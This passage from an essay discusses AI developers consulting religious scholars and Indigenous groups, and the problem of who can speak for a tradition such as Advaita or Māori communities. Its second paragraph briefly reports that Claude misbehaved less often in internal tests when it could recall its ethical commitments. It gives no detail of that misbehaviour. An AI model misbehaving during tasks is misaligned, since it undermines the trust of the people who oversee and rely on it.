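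The participants have not yet produced any binding commitments. Shields wants an eventual "set of norms or principles" that companies will follow, according to CP24's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026), but the covenant will be voluntary and have no legal authority. A separate gathering in Athens endorsed a text with five principles, which the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action* lists as accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. These principles give developers no guidance on which version of a tradition a model should present.

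Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and states that the company does not want to align its models with any one tradition. The talks were mainly about how to give a model good character. One led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task, and Claude misbehaved less often in several internal tests. Such reminders may make Claude more trustworthy, but they wouldn't add to its knowledge of a particular tradition, such as the rulings of the Maliki school of Islamic law.

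Many participants in Anthropic's meetings with religious scholars signed agreements not to reveal unpublished research, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). Meghan Sullivan, a Notre Dame philosopher who attended a meeting of Christians from several denominations, was impressed by how seriously Anthropic's staff engaged with religion. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told the Associated Press in a report carried by CP24 that such efforts are at best a distraction.

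### Who speaks for a tradition

The anthropologist Webb Keane warns in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) that treating religion as a rule book favours scriptural faiths, above all Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, fears that AI will mix traditions together until none of them makes sense. Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude, Forgetting Us* adds that when traditions conflict, a model settles the conflict before the user sees anything.

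The choice of representatives can narrow a tradition from the start. Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics*, reports on the company's contact with Swami Sarvapriyananda, the Advaita teacher whose lectures Mandikal turned into a chatbot. He is well qualified to explain Advaita, but the subjects included consciousness, and a follower of the rival Dvaita school might give Anthropic very different advice. Treating either of them as the voice of Hinduism would mean taking a side in a dispute among Hindus.

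Indigenous organisations face the same question. The Māori commentator Taiuru calls Māori themselves "perhaps the biggest culprit" in commercialising their language, citing dictionaries that charge for access and Māori translators who don't share new terms. He complains that nobody objects until a Māori-owned business feels threatened. His criticism doesn't show that Te Hiku lacks authority over its own archive, but five northern iwi can't give permission on behalf of every Māori speaker.

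The people who made a recording, or their descendants, can often decide whether a developer may use it, but they may have no special authority to decide which telling or ruling is correct. Local Contexts has a label for items in which several communities have an interest. Developers could keep a similar record of their consultations, listing each adviser's branch of the tradition and the points on which advisers disagreed. Agreements to protect unpublished research need not prevent a company from publishing this record.
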